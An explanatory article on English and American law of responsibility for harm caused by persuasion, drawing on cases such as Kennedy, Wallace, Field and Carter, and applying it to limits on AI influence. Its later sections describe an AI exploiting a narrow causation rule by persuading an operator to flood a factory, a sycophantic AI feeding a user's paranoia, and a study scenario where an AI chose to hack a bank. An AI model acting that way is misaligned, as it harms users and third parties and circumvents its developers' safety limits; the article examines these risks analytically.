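# Legal responsibility for harm caused by persuading others, and its use as a model for limits on AI influence

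## How persuasion becomes a legal question

People constantly influence one another's choices, as when a salesman praises a car or a sister argues for a divorce, and courts ignore most of it. Persuasion becomes a legal question when the choice leads to harm. A court must then decide whether the person who influenced the choice (the persuader) is responsible for the harm, even though someone else (the persuaded person) made the choice and the persuader may never have touched anyone.

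English and American law has no single doctrine of responsibility for harm caused by persuasion. Judges and legislators developed separate rules for suicide, murder plots, gifts to trusted advisers and false rumours about shares, and the rules differ in what the parties must prove. They share concepts of causation and mental states, and many of the hard cases depend on those concepts.

Often the harm falls on the persuaded person, who may take their own life after weeks of urging or sign away their house to an adviser. The fatal act can look ordinary. In October 2015 Peter Farquhar, aged 69, drank a large quantity of whisky while he had a prescription sedative in his body, and died. He knew it was whisky and drank it willingly. But he did not know that Benjamin Field, who gave it to him, was only posing as his loving partner and wanted him dead, as the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Benjamin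 Luke Field v R* (2026) recounts. The prosecution alleged that the motive was a fraud over Farquhar's will. An English jury convicted Field of murder in 2019, and lawyers have argued ever since over whether Farquhar's drinking was his own free choice, given what Field was hiding.

The persuaded person may instead harm a third party, as when someone talks an angry man into shooting a rival. The gunman's guilt is usually clear, and the dispute is over whether the persuader shares it. When the persuaded person is the only victim, the persuader often cannot be liable as an accessory, because in England an adult who harms only himself usually commits no crime.

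The harm may also fall on an institution that many people share, such as a market. A trader who places large orders, intending to cancel them, gives everyone else a false picture of demand. Other traders act on it, the price moves, and people who never saw the orders buy or sell at the wrong price. It may be impossible to name any one person the trader persuaded. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that financial regulators generally understand market manipulation as conduct that gives a false sense of real supply and demand.

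### Punishing, compensating and undoing

The branch of law determines how a court can respond to harmful persuasion. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and the court punishes. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt in both England and the United States, and for serious crimes it must nearly always prove something about the defendant's state of mind. Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. In a tort case, the injured person sues, usually for compensation, and needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A careless defendant can often be held liable even without intending harm.

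Equity, which is less familiar, is a body of rules that grew up in the English Court of Chancery and that ordinary courts in both countries now apply. It matters for persuasion because it allows a judge to undo a transaction, for example by cancelling a gift or contract or ordering a house returned. The judge mainly considers whether the giver's consent was sound, so the recipient may have to return the property even if they committed no crime.

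The same facts can have several legal consequences. An adviser who lies to a client to get her savings may go to prison for fraud, owe her damages for deceit, and have to return the money if a court sets the transfer aside.

### Factual and legal causation

Some crimes, such as soliciting a murder, are complete before anyone is harmed. When liability depends on a harmful result, the conduct must have caused that result. Lawyers divide this requirement into two parts, the first of which is factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the conduct.

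An act can contribute to a harm and still fail the test. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), Marcus Burrage had sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user who died after a binge that also included oxycodone and other drugs. A federal statute set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the drug. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to Banka's death. Neither could say that he would have lived without it, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The U.S. Supreme Court held that contributing to the death was not enough. It gave the example of a baseball game in which the first batter hits a home run. If the team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run, but nobody would say that of a 5–2 win.

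Persuasion makes this harder to prove, because no one can rerun a decision with one of the influences removed. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study by researchers mostly at Google, note that a person's beliefs and actions may not trace back to any single set of influences. Suppose a friend and an online forum both urge a man in despair to end his life, and each makes his death more likely. Under the reasoning in *Burrage*, that alone would not make either a cause. American courts sometimes relax the test, most often where two independent causes would each have been sufficient (one attacker fatally stabs the victim at the moment another shoots him), and several state courts ask only whether the conduct was a "substantial" or "contributing" factor. The outcome can therefore depend on the wording of the statute and the state in which the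 case arises.

Factual causation also includes too much. A murderer's parents are a factual cause of the murder, because it would not have happened without them. Courts therefore also ask whether a factual cause is close enough to the harm to carry responsibility. This second requirement is legal causation, which American lawyers usually call proximate cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it has no definition as crisp as the one for factual causation. Judges say that a cause must be direct, or not too remote, or that the harm must have been foreseeable, and these tests sometimes lead to different results.

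Two English cases illustrate how courts decide whether someone legally caused a death. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a woman who then refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds, knowing that she would die without it. The court upheld his conviction for manslaughter because an attacker must take his victim as he finds her, including her beliefs. In *R v Hughes* (2013), Mr Hughes was driving his family home without insurance when an overtired driver who had taken heroin veered across the road, hit his camper van and died. Prosecutors charged Hughes with causing the death while driving uninsured. The collision would not have happened if the van had not been there, but the UK Supreme Court ruled for Hughes because nothing in the way he drove was open to criticism. The judges also noted that compulsory insurance exists to compensate innocent victims, a matter of civil law, while Hughes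 faced criminal punishment for homicide because he had failed to pay for it.

The most important limit on a persuader's legal responsibility is that another person's later free and informed choice ordinarily breaks the chain of causation. Intent, however, can favor liability. Under an old common-law maxim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the working rules of causation, no harm is too remote if the defendant intended it.

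### The ladder of mental states

The *Model Penal Code* gives the clearest statement of what mental state a defendant must have had. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, published it in 1962 as a template, and many US states have drawn on it. It sets out four levels of fault and allows some offences that require no fault.

Take a stallholder who persuades a customer that a basket of wild mushrooms is safe. She eats them and dies. If he talked her into it because he wanted her dead, he acted with purpose: her death was his conscious object. Perhaps he bore her no ill will and only wanted the sale, but recognised the mushrooms as death caps and was practically certain they would kill her. Then he acted with knowledge. If he noticed that a few looked wrong, realised there was a serious risk and kept up his patter anyway, he was reckless, provided the risk was substantial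 and unjustifiable and ignoring it was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. He was negligent if the danger never crossed his mind but should have. Finally, suppose he had an expert check every mushroom, and the expert made a mistake. He is then guilty of a crime only under a rule of strict liability, for example a food-safety offence of selling poisonous goods that requires no fault at all. (Hughes's lack of insurance was an offence of this type, which a driver can commit because a broker mislaid a form.)

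Purpose and knowledge are subjective standards, because they depend on what the stallholder actually thought. Negligence is an objective standard that measures him against a reasonable person. Recklessness has elements of both, since he must have been aware of the risk and a jury then judges how badly he behaved in ignoring it. Negligence under the Code must also be gross, which is more than a claimant in tort ordinarily needs to show.

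Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a seller who wanted the customer dead meets a requirement of recklessness. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. A person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. This rule matters for anyone who suspects what their persuasion is doing and avoids finding out.

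English law also ranks mental states by blameworthiness, but it divides them differently. Its highest level is intention, and a jury may find intention where the defendant knew that death was a virtually certain result of his act, even if he did not want it. The mushroom seller who only wanted the sale could therefore be guilty of murder in England.

### Four ways to influence a choice

The ladder describes the persuader's state of mind. The methods of persuasion are a separate matter, and philosophers have done more than lawyers to classify them. Suppose a nephew wants his elderly aunt to sell him her house cheaply. If he shows her the heating bills and the price of a flat near her friends, he is using rational persuasion, which Gabriel and colleagues define as influence that appeals to a person's rational faculties, including by giving reasons. If he falsely tells her that the council has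 condemned the roof, he is using deception, which aims to create a false belief. If he threatens to hurt her unless she signs, he is using coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. Carroll and colleagues observe that coercion does not impair the victim's reasoning, since the aunt still reasons well when she chooses to sign rather than be hurt.

Manipulation is harder to define. The nephew might raise the subject every night when she is tired, hint that the family thinks she is selfish, and let her begin to doubt that she can manage alone. He could do all this without saying anything false, and she would still be able to refuse. A rough definition of manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses. *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) defines it as influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective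 choice, which leaves a court to decide how much is sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) offers nagging and guilt trips as counterexamples to some philosophers' view that manipulation must be hidden, since both are hard to miss and most people call them manipulative. It also describes a surgeon who knows that patients agree to an operation more readily when told of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% death rate. Both figures are true and the surgeon has to mention one of them first, but there is no agreement on whether choosing the more persuasive one is manipulation.

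This vagueness helps explain why neither English nor American law has a general wrong of manipulation. The nephew who lies about the roof may be guilty of fraud, and the one who makes threats will fall under the rules on duress or blackmail. The one who wears his aunt down may lose the house under the equitable doctrine of undue influence, but much depends on how far she relied on him. Without that kind of relationship, he may face no legal consequences. Carroll and colleagues find rules against manipulation scattered across contract, tort, competition, consumer and employment law, with no common account of manipulation behind them. Even "market manipulation" mostly involves false signals, so it is closer to deception. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, favours recognising a moral right against manipulation but warns that a general legal right could be both vague and too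 broad. He would start by banning the most egregious practices.

Rational persuasion can also be unlawful. Someone who uses only rational argument to urge a hired killer to take a job has still solicited a murder. Some legal tests concern the method of influence and others concern its aim, so a persuader can pass one and fail the other.

### Persuasion by AI systems

An AI system could obey a rule against harming people directly and still talk a lonely user into suicide, give an angry one reasons for violence, or move thousands of investors into the same bad trade, because each time a human being would make the final choice. Gabriel and colleagues count self-harm and violence against others among the possible results of influence by AI assistants. Such influence can be unintended. Carroll and colleagues explain that a system can pick up manipulative habits from the human writing in its training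 data, or from training that rewards it for users' approval or clicks. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never meant it to persuade anyone of this. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) use the episode as an example of inadvertent persuasion, and they warn that widespread, highly persuasive systems could contribute to people losing control of their own future. The usual tests of fault assume a human persuader whose state of mind a court can examine, but in a case like LaMDA's it is not obvious whose mind the court would examine.

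## When another person's choice breaks the chain of causation

Before examining a persuader's state of mind, a court may decide that he did not legally cause the harm. A later event can cut off an earlier actor's responsibility. English lawyers call such an event a *novus actus interveniens*, Latin for "new intervening act", and American courts usually call it a superseding cause. The event can be natural, such as a freak flood, but in cases of persuasion it is another person's choice.

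English criminal courts reason roughly as follows. If another person's act came after the defendant's and contributed to the harm, they ask whether that act was free, deliberate and informed, meaning that the person acted without compulsion, meant to do what they did, and knew the facts that mattered. If so, the defendant's responsibility stops there, even if he could easily have predicted the act. Otherwise, the chain of causation normally holds unless nobody could reasonably have foreseen the act.

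### The prepared syringe

The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself, gave the syringe back and died shortly afterwards (facts as summarised by Lady Justice Sharp in *Wallace, R v*, 2018). A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. To support that verdict, the prosecution needed an unlawful act that had caused the death. It relied on the Offences Against the Person Act 1861, which makes it a crime to administer a noxious substance to someone or cause someone to take it. Kennedy had not administered the heroin, because the man injected himself. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that Kennedy had not caused the man to take it either, because the man knew what he was doing and chose to do it. The judges quashed the conviction.

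They also held, as a general rule, that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when "a fully informed and responsible adult" freely takes the drug and dies. The Court of Appeal quoted this answer in its 2026 judgment on Benjamin Field. The rule makes no exception for a supplier who could foresee the overdose.

Lord Bingham explained the decision by quoting what the criminal lawyer Glanville Williams wrote about persuasion in 1989. Williams said that one person may give another reasons for doing something, or tell them that it will benefit them or is their duty, and so make them much more likely to do it. But this does not cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil, because their decision starts a new chain of causation. On this view, someone who persuades a competent adult with honest argument does not cause what the adult then does.

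Lord Bingham listed exceptions to the law's assumption that people act freely: the young, the vulnerable, people who are not fully responsible for their actions, and cases of duress, necessity, deception or mistake. Most cases against persuaders depend on showing that one of these exceptions applies to the persuaded person.

The prosecution also could not treat Kennedy as an accessory, because the dead man had committed no crime by injecting himself. When a persuaded person harms somebody else, English law can usually hold the persuader liable as an accessory. The causation rule therefore gives the most protection to persuaders whose only victim is the person they persuaded.

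### Choices made under pressure

In *R v Pagett* (1983), a man took a 16-year-old girl hostage and used her as a shield in a stand-off with armed police. He fired at the officers, who instinctively fired back and killed her. He argued on appeal that the trial judge should have let the jury decide whether his own shooting was a substantial cause of her death. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction for manslaughter. It held that a reasonable act of self-defence, or an act done to carry out a legal duty, is not free in the sense needed to break the chain of causation.

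Courts take a similar approach when a victim flees an attacker. In *R v Roberts* (1971), a young woman jumped from a moving car after the driver made advances and tried to take off her coat. Her jump would have broken the chain only if no reasonable person could have foreseen it. The court upheld the driver's conviction for assault.

*Wallace* tested how far this reasoning extends. In September 2015 Berlinah Wallace woke her former partner, Mark van Dongen, and threw a glass of sulphuric acid in his face. He spent four months in a coma, lost a lower leg and most of his sight, and was permanently paralysed from the neck down. Fourteen months after the attack his father took him to a hospital in Belgium, where doctors told him that the paralysis would never improve. He applied for euthanasia, which is lawful there, and doctors ended his life with an injection in January 2017.

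Belgian law allows euthanasia only if the patient is competent and the request is voluntary, considered and free of outside pressure. Both sides at Wallace's murder trial agreed that the doctors had met those conditions. The trial judge therefore ruled that van Dongen's request and the doctors' response were free and voluntary acts, and she withdrew the murder charge from the jury.

The Court of Appeal reversed her ruling. Sharp reasoned that van Dongen would never have faced the choice without the attack, and was still suffering its effects when he made it. A jury could conclude that this was not the "free and unfettered volition" that the rule requires. The Belgian finding that he acted voluntarily did not settle the matter, because it concerned a different legal question. She also thought it would be odd if an attacker were responsible for the death of a victim who could still take his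 own life, but not for the death of one too badly paralysed to do so.

The ruling meant only that a jury could find causation. At the retrial in May 2018, the jury acquitted Wallace of murder, according to *Richard Smith QC secures the acquittal of Berlinah Wallace* (Guildhall Chambers, 2018), a report on behalf of her defence barrister. The jury convicted her of throwing the acid with intent to injure, and Mrs Justice Davies sentenced her for that offence in *R v Berlinah Wallace* (2018). English juries give no reasons, so the jury may have acquitted her of murder because it was not sure of causation or because it was not sure she had the intent that murder requires.

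Academic critics, including the criminal lawyers Andrew Simester and Bob Sullivan, say that *Wallace* departs from *Kennedy*. Van Dongen was competent and informed, and he thought about his decision for weeks, but he had no acceptable alternative. Sharp distinguished the cases by saying that the man in *Kennedy* was not responding to extreme circumstances that the defendant had unlawfully created. If that distinction holds, a persuader who only argues is much less likely to be held liable than one who first makes the other person's life unbearable.

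### How much the persuaded person must know

The dispute in Peter Farquhar's case was over whether his choice was informed. The trial judge told the jury it could find that Field caused the death by giving Farquhar the drink, unless Farquhar knew the drink was meant to kill him.

The Court of Appeal approved that direction in 2021, using an example in which someone coaxes a weak swimmer into the water by promising to help him, while secretly planning to let him drown. Because the promise is false, the swim is more dangerous than the swimmer believes, so his choice is not informed. The court thought Farquhar was in a similar position, since he believed he was drinking with a partner who would look after him.

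In April 2026 a different panel of the Court of Appeal disagreed. Farquhar often drank whisky, and nothing suggested that he thought he was in danger or was counting on Field to rescue him. Field had deceived him, but the trial judge had not asked the jury to decide whether the deception led him to drink. The judges saw no important legal difference between Field handing over the whisky and Kennedy handing over the heroin, and they found the murder conviction unsafe.

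They would have taken a different view if the prosecution had proved that Field secretly gave Farquhar the sedative, intending him to drink on top of it and die. Farquhar would then not have chosen to take the drug, and his decision to drink would not have been fully informed, because the drug made the whisky much more dangerous. On this reasoning, someone who deceives a person about what they are drinking can remain responsible for the resulting harm, but hiding a motive is not enough by itself.

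The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the prosecution's appeal in Benjamin Field's murder case in December 2026. It held that the trial judge had misdirected the jury on whether Peter Farquhar's decision to consume the whisky and the sedative broke the chain of causation, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. Field now faces a second trial, according to Hits Radio's *Benjamin Field to face retrial for murder of Peter Farquhar*.

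### Hart and Honoré on causes and reasons

The phrase "free, deliberate, and informed" comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959, second edition 1985), by the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They aimed to describe the ordinary idea of causation that they believed judges were already using. Any event has many necessary conditions, such as the oxygen in the air when a house burns down. Hart and Honoré argued that people call a condition a cause only if it is a free, informed, voluntary human act or an abnormal event or coincidence, and treat the rest as background. On their account, if such an act or event comes between an earlier act and the harm, it is the cause and the earlier act is part of the background.

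The theory fits much of the case law. It also helps explain why criminal law distinguishes the person who commits a crime from the person who encourages it. If encouragement caused the crime in the ordinary way, the law would have little need for a separate category of accessory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two objections to the theory that causal chains break suddenly. First, the theory cannot explain why legal responsibility also fades gradually with distance and the number of steps. Second, if justice depends on what actually caused what, it is doubtful that guilt should depend on how most people talk about causes.

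Persuasion is an awkward case for the theory. People readily say that a friend talked someone into a divorce, meaning that the friend influenced the decision but that it was still free. Hart and Honoré therefore recognised a separate relation, in which one person gives another a reason to act. Suppose Anna tells Ben that a colleague has been stealing from him, hoping that Ben will hit the man, and he does. For the relation to hold, Ben must have understood what she told him, it must have been at least part of his reason for hitting the man, and he must have decided to do so only after hearing it. Usually Anna must also have intended him to do it, though Hart and Honoré made an exception for someone who merely gives advice.

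If all this is true, Anna induced the assault, although Ben acted freely and she did not cause it the way a stove boils a kettle. Nobody has to show that Ben, or people like him, always react to such news with violence. If Anna had threatened Ben, or lied to him about something that mattered to his decision, Hart and Honoré would have been more willing to say that she made him do it, because his choice would not have been fully voluntary.

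This relation makes some problems of proof easier. It may be impossible to prove that the despairing man urged on by a friend and an online forum would have lived if either had been absent, but his messages or a diary may show that both were among his reasons. Hart and Honoré's account lets the law connect a persuader to a choice without saying that the persuader caused it. It does not settle which persuaders deserve punishment, since someone who gives good advice also gives reasons.

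It is not entirely settled whether a persuaded person's choice breaks the chain at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Anglo-American law lists several conditions for a later human act to do so. One is that the defendant did not supply the later actor's motive. Another is that the later actor was seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm. Under the first condition, a persuader who gives someone an entirely new motive to kill could remain a legal cause of the killing. English criminal courts follow Glanville Williams's passage, which implies the opposite.

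### Foreseeability and the scope of the risk

American tort law puts much less weight on whether the later choice was free. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is a non-binding summary of the law that state courts often follow. Section 29 limits a defendant's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Section 34 applies the same limit when someone else's independent act also helped cause the harm.

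Suppose a building manager carelessly leaves the front door unlocked and a burglar robs a tenant. Even though the burglar acted freely, deliberately and knowing what he was doing, the manager can still be liable, because the risk of burglary is the main reason it was careless to leave the door unlocked. If the burglar also trips on the stairs and breaks a neighbour's vase, the manager's liability for the vase is more doubtful. English civil courts sometimes reach similar results. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), the House of Lords held that the government could be liable when young offenders escaped from careless guards and damaged a yacht.

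The same approach can apply to persuasion. A fitness trainer who talks a client into lifting a dangerously heavy weight can be liable for a torn muscle, because the risk of injury is what made the advice careless. He is not liable if a bus hits the client on the way home, even though the client would not have been on that street without the session. If the advice was sensible, the client has no claim even if the muscle tears.

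Many courts ask instead whether the harm, or the later act, was foreseeable. The answer can depend on how specifically they describe it. In *R v Maybin* (2012), two brothers knocked a man unconscious in a Canadian bar, and the bouncer then punched him in the head. The man died, and doctors could not tell whose blows had killed him. Few people would have predicted that a bouncer would hit an unconscious man, but further violence in a bar fight is much less surprising. The Supreme Court of Canada held that only the general nature of the later act and the risk of harm had to be foreseeable. A persuader who angers someone might similarly foresee some violence, but not the stabbing of a particular neighbour six weeks later.

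The two approaches can give opposite answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a man who sets a bomb against a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill a guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves. The fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion. Under the usual rule on intervening acts, the bomber did not legally cause the guard's death. If the only question is whether the guard died from the danger that made the bombing wrong, he clearly did. (In most places he would be guilty of a serious attempt offence in any case.)

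### Is legal causation just policy?

Some lawyers think all these tests hide the real decision. In the 1920s Henry Edgerton and Leon Green argued that judges weigh the interests at stake, decide who should pay, and then call that person's conduct the proximate cause. Both were American legal realists, who doubted that legal rules alone determine how cases come out. An old New York rule about railway fires is one of the best examples of such a decision. If sparks from a train burned down a town, the railway had to pay only for the house that the sparks had ignited directly, not for those that caught fire from it. Nothing about how fire spreads explains that limit, but its defenders said it protected a young industry from ruinous claims.

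Judges sometimes say similar things. Lord Bingham wrote in *Kennedy* that causation is not a single, unvarying concept that courts can apply without regard to context. In *Wallace*, Sharp accepted that decisions about causation necessarily involve policy and value judgments. She also quoted the Supreme Court of Canada's advice to consider whether a conviction would amount to "punishing a moral innocent".

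The opposing argument is that people deserve punishment, or owe compensation, because of the harm they actually caused. If that is right, a judge who calls an act a "cause" because doing so is the best policy has ignored the fact that was supposed to justify the punishment or compensation.

The English cases partly support the critics. A desire to hold an acid attacker responsible may well have shaped the decision in *Wallace*, and it is hard to distinguish van Dongen's choice from the heroin user's without a moral judgment about how van Dongen came to face his. But Field had drugged and defrauded a lonely man and, on the jury's finding, wanted him dead, and he still won his appeal on a point about free choice. That result would be hard to explain if causation were only a way of holding responsible whoever most deserves punishment. The rules seem to constrain judges but leave room for policy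 in borderline cases, especially over what counts as "free" and "informed".

### How people assign blame

Experiments suggest that most people partly excuse someone who was manipulated into doing wrong. Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating Morality*, gave participants stories about someone who did wrong in a situation that a third party had brought about. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less when the third party had intended the wrong. The effect appeared only when the act closely matched what the third party had intended, and Phillips and Shaw traced it to a change in how participants understood the third party's causal role.

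Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo's *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (2017) reports seven experiments on which features of manipulation lead people to hold the manipulated person less responsible. Judgments of responsibility fell most when the manipulator bypassed that person's mental states, so that the outcome no longer depended on what the person wanted or believed. Ordinary argument works through those states, so these results suggest that it would excuse the persuaded person much less.

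These findings fit the 2021 judgment on Field better than the 2026 one, because a hidden intention mattered to participants even though it did not change the physical act. Participants could also give partial blame to each person, while a jury deciding whether someone caused a death has to answer yes or no.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports a similar study involving an AI system. Participants in the UK and the US read about a user, Henry Brown, and an AI that together caused millions of dollars in losses at a fictional bank. In one version, Brown told the AI to make money quickly by breaking into accounts, and it did. In another, he told it only to make money quickly, and the AI chose to do it by hacking. Another 160 people later read the story with the roles swapped, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown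 did the hacking. All participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses and how much it was to blame.

| Version of the story | Instructor: cause | Instructor: blame | Hacker: cause | Hacker: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the bank | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| AI tells human to hack the bank | 56 | 57 | 84 | 87 |
| Human tells AI only to make money | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
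| AI tells human only to make money | 27 | 26 | 93 | 94 |

Participants held the human more responsible than the AI when the instruction was to hack, whether the human gave the instruction or carried it out. When the instruction was only to make money, they put most of the responsibility on whoever chose and committed the crime, though they held a human in that role more responsible than an AI.

Participants gave the AI that told Brown to hack the bank a causation score of 56, even though Brown could have refused. If they had reasoned like the House of Lords in *Kennedy*, the score should have been close to zero. They were not simply applying the but-for test either, because they rated Brown much higher as a cause than the AI while thinking the losses about equally likely without the AI's part as without Brown's (31 and 29 on the same scale).

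Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous than a human, so a human who obeys an AI seems freer than an AI that obeys a human, but they did not measure perceived control directly. In a further experiment, the AI hacked the bank on a user's instruction after its developer had discovered the danger in testing and released it anyway. Participants gave the user (86) and the developer (78) higher ratings for causation than the AI (54).

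The study is limited as evidence about persuasion because the AI gives Brown an instruction, and readers never see it argue with him or wear him down. They might have judged Brown more gently if he had resisted for weeks before giving in. The version in which the AI tells him to hack the bank also calls it a "rogue" system, and the vaguer version does not, so that word may explain part of the gap between 56 and 27.

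### Causation as a limit on an AI system

Suppose a developer forbids an AI system to cause harm and defines "cause" as the House of Lords did in *Kennedy*. The system may not open a valve that would flood a factory, but it may give the night operator accurate evidence that the owners have cheated him and argue that flooding the factory would be a just response. The operator is a competent adult who knows what the valve does, so if he opens it, he alone counts as causing the harm. The more fully the system informs him, the stronger its excuse becomes. The rule would therefore give a system that aims to flood the factory, but cannot open the valve itself, a strong reason to persuade him to do it.

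The definition would still count the harm against the system if it lied about what the valve did or threatened the operator, because his choice would not be free and informed. *Field* suggests that this protection could be narrow. The choice might still count as the operator's if the system hid its purpose from him but said nothing false about the valve.

Human law supplements the rule on intervening acts with separate offences for encouraging crime. A person who talked the operator into flooding the factory could be prosecuted for encouragement whether or not a court found that they had caused the flood. A developer who copied only the rule on intervening acts would give the AI system the excuse that human persuaders have, without the offences that make that excuse tolerable.

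Holding advisers responsible for every foreseeable harm would be too strict. A doctor can foresee that a few patients will misuse what she tells them. When an AI system answers millions of questions about painkillers, divorce and mountain walks, some of its answers are practically certain to lead to harm, even if every one of them is sound. If the system were held responsible for each of those harms, the safest policy would be to refuse to answer.

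The approach in section 29 of the *Restatement* is more workable. A system that recommends a mountain route and leaves out an avalanche warning would be responsible for harm from an avalanche, but not for harm from a quarrel between the walkers on the way up. Applying this approach requires first deciding what makes advice wrongful. That is fairly easy for avalanche warnings, but much harder when a system urges someone to leave a marriage, because people disagree about which risks a good adviser should take with another person's life. A rule about causation cannot settle that disagreement.

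Hart and Honoré's relation of giving reasons suggests a narrower limit, under which a harm counts against the system if it gave the person a reason for the harmful act and intended them to act on it. This would cover the conversation about the valve but not the mountain advice. However, it would miss harms caused by a system that had learned to agree with its users because they rate agreement highly. Such a system might confirm a frightened man's belief that his neighbours are plotting against him, and so give him a reason to attack them without intending him to do so.

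## Encouraging a person to harm themselves

If a competent adult's free choice always broke the chain of causation, nobody who talked such a person into suicide would be responsible for the death. American tort law long came close to that position by treating suicide as a superseding cause. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Co.* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision became mentally ill and killed himself eight months later. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the railway was not liable for his death because his own act was the proximate cause.

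Courts now make an exception when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, usually because the person was in custody or in hospital. In the English case *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), officers knew that a prisoner might try to kill himself and failed to keep him safe. A doctor had found no sign of mental illness, so the prisoner may well have chosen freely. The House of Lords still held the police liable, because a duty to prevent an act would be worthless if the act itself ended liability. It halved the damages because the prisoner was partly responsible.

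California courts are reluctant to extend the duty to prevent suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued the pastors who had counselled their son before he killed himself. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors, unlike a psychiatric hospital, had no such duty. The developer of a chatbot that people confide in could argue that it is more like a pastor than a hospital. That argument would be weaker against a claim that the chatbot had increased the user's risk of suicide.

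Another exception applies to defendants who caused the mental state that led to the suicide. Under the American Law Institute's older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a defendant who carelessly injured someone can be liable for that person's suicide if the injury left them unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. A California appeal court went further in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). It held that if the defendant meant to cause serious mental distress, and the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, the family can win even if the person knew what he was doing.

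English law reached a similar result in a negligence case, *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008). A factory accident left Thomas Corr severely depressed, and he killed himself nearly six years later. Lord Bingham, who had explained the *Kennedy* decision months before, held the employer liable. He reasoned that the depression had impaired Corr's judgment, so his suicide was not a fully voluntary choice.

### Carter and the overpowered will

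Prosecutors in Massachusetts used similar reasoning to convict a persuader of homicide. Conrad Roy, 18, killed himself in his truck in July 2014. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, 17, lived in another town and rarely saw him in person. According to the state's Supreme Judicial Court in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019), she first urged him to get professional help. After he refused, she helped him plan his death, played down his worries about his family and scolded him for delaying. Roy had attempted suicide several times before, but each time he had stopped or sought rescue.

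The trial judge, sitting without a jury, found that Carter's weeks of pressure on Roy were reckless but had not caused his death. Roy had done his own research and made his own preparations, which the judge called a "chain of self-causation". Roy broke that chain when he became frightened and got out of the truck. Carter, who was on the phone with him, told him to get back in, and he did. She then listened without calling for help. The judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts means causing a death by wanton or reckless conduct, and she received 15 months in jail.

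On appeal, the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts thought Carter's recklessness was obvious and treated causation as the hard question. It upheld the conviction because it read the judge's finding as including coercion, "in the sense of overpowering the victim's will". Roy was mentally ill and in the middle of a suicide attempt, and Carter was his closest confidant. The court also rejected her free-speech defence because she was being punished for a course of reckless conduct, even though she carried it out in words.

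*Carter* therefore allows a homicide conviction without any lie or threat, if the persuaded person is fragile enough and the pressure is strong enough. But it is hard to say how a court would recognise an overpowered will. Roy could have hung up, and if the main evidence that Carter overpowered him is that he obeyed her, then anyone who follows bad advice could be said to have been overpowered. The crucial evidence was also thin. Nobody recorded the call, and the account of what she told him came from a text message she sent a friend two months later. Massachusetts prosecutors later charged another young woman, Inyoung You, in similar circumstances, but she pleaded guilty, so no appeal court examined the theory in her case.

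### Encouraging and assisting in Minnesota

Minnesota had a statute that made it a crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to act as someone who "intentionally advises, encourages, or assists" a suicide. William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota man, posed online as a suicidal young nurse and befriended Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old in England, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Canada. He recommended a method to each and falsely promised that he would die too. Both killed themselves. A trial judge convicted him of advising and encouraging the two suicides.

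The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed the convictions in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel* (2014). The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects freedom of speech but has exceptions for speech that forms part of a crime or incites one. Neither exception applied, because suicide was not a crime in any of the three places involved. The exception for fraud did not apply either, because Melchert-Dinkel had gained nothing of material value by lying. The state therefore had to show that its statute served a compelling interest and was narrowly drawn to serve it.

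Preserving life was clearly a compelling interest, but the judges thought a ban on "advising" or "encouraging" was too broad, because it could cover general support or an opinion in favour of suicide expressed to a friend. They struck out both words and kept "assists", which they defined as giving a particular person what that person needs to commit suicide. Instructions on a method can meet that definition, even if the defendant provides only words.

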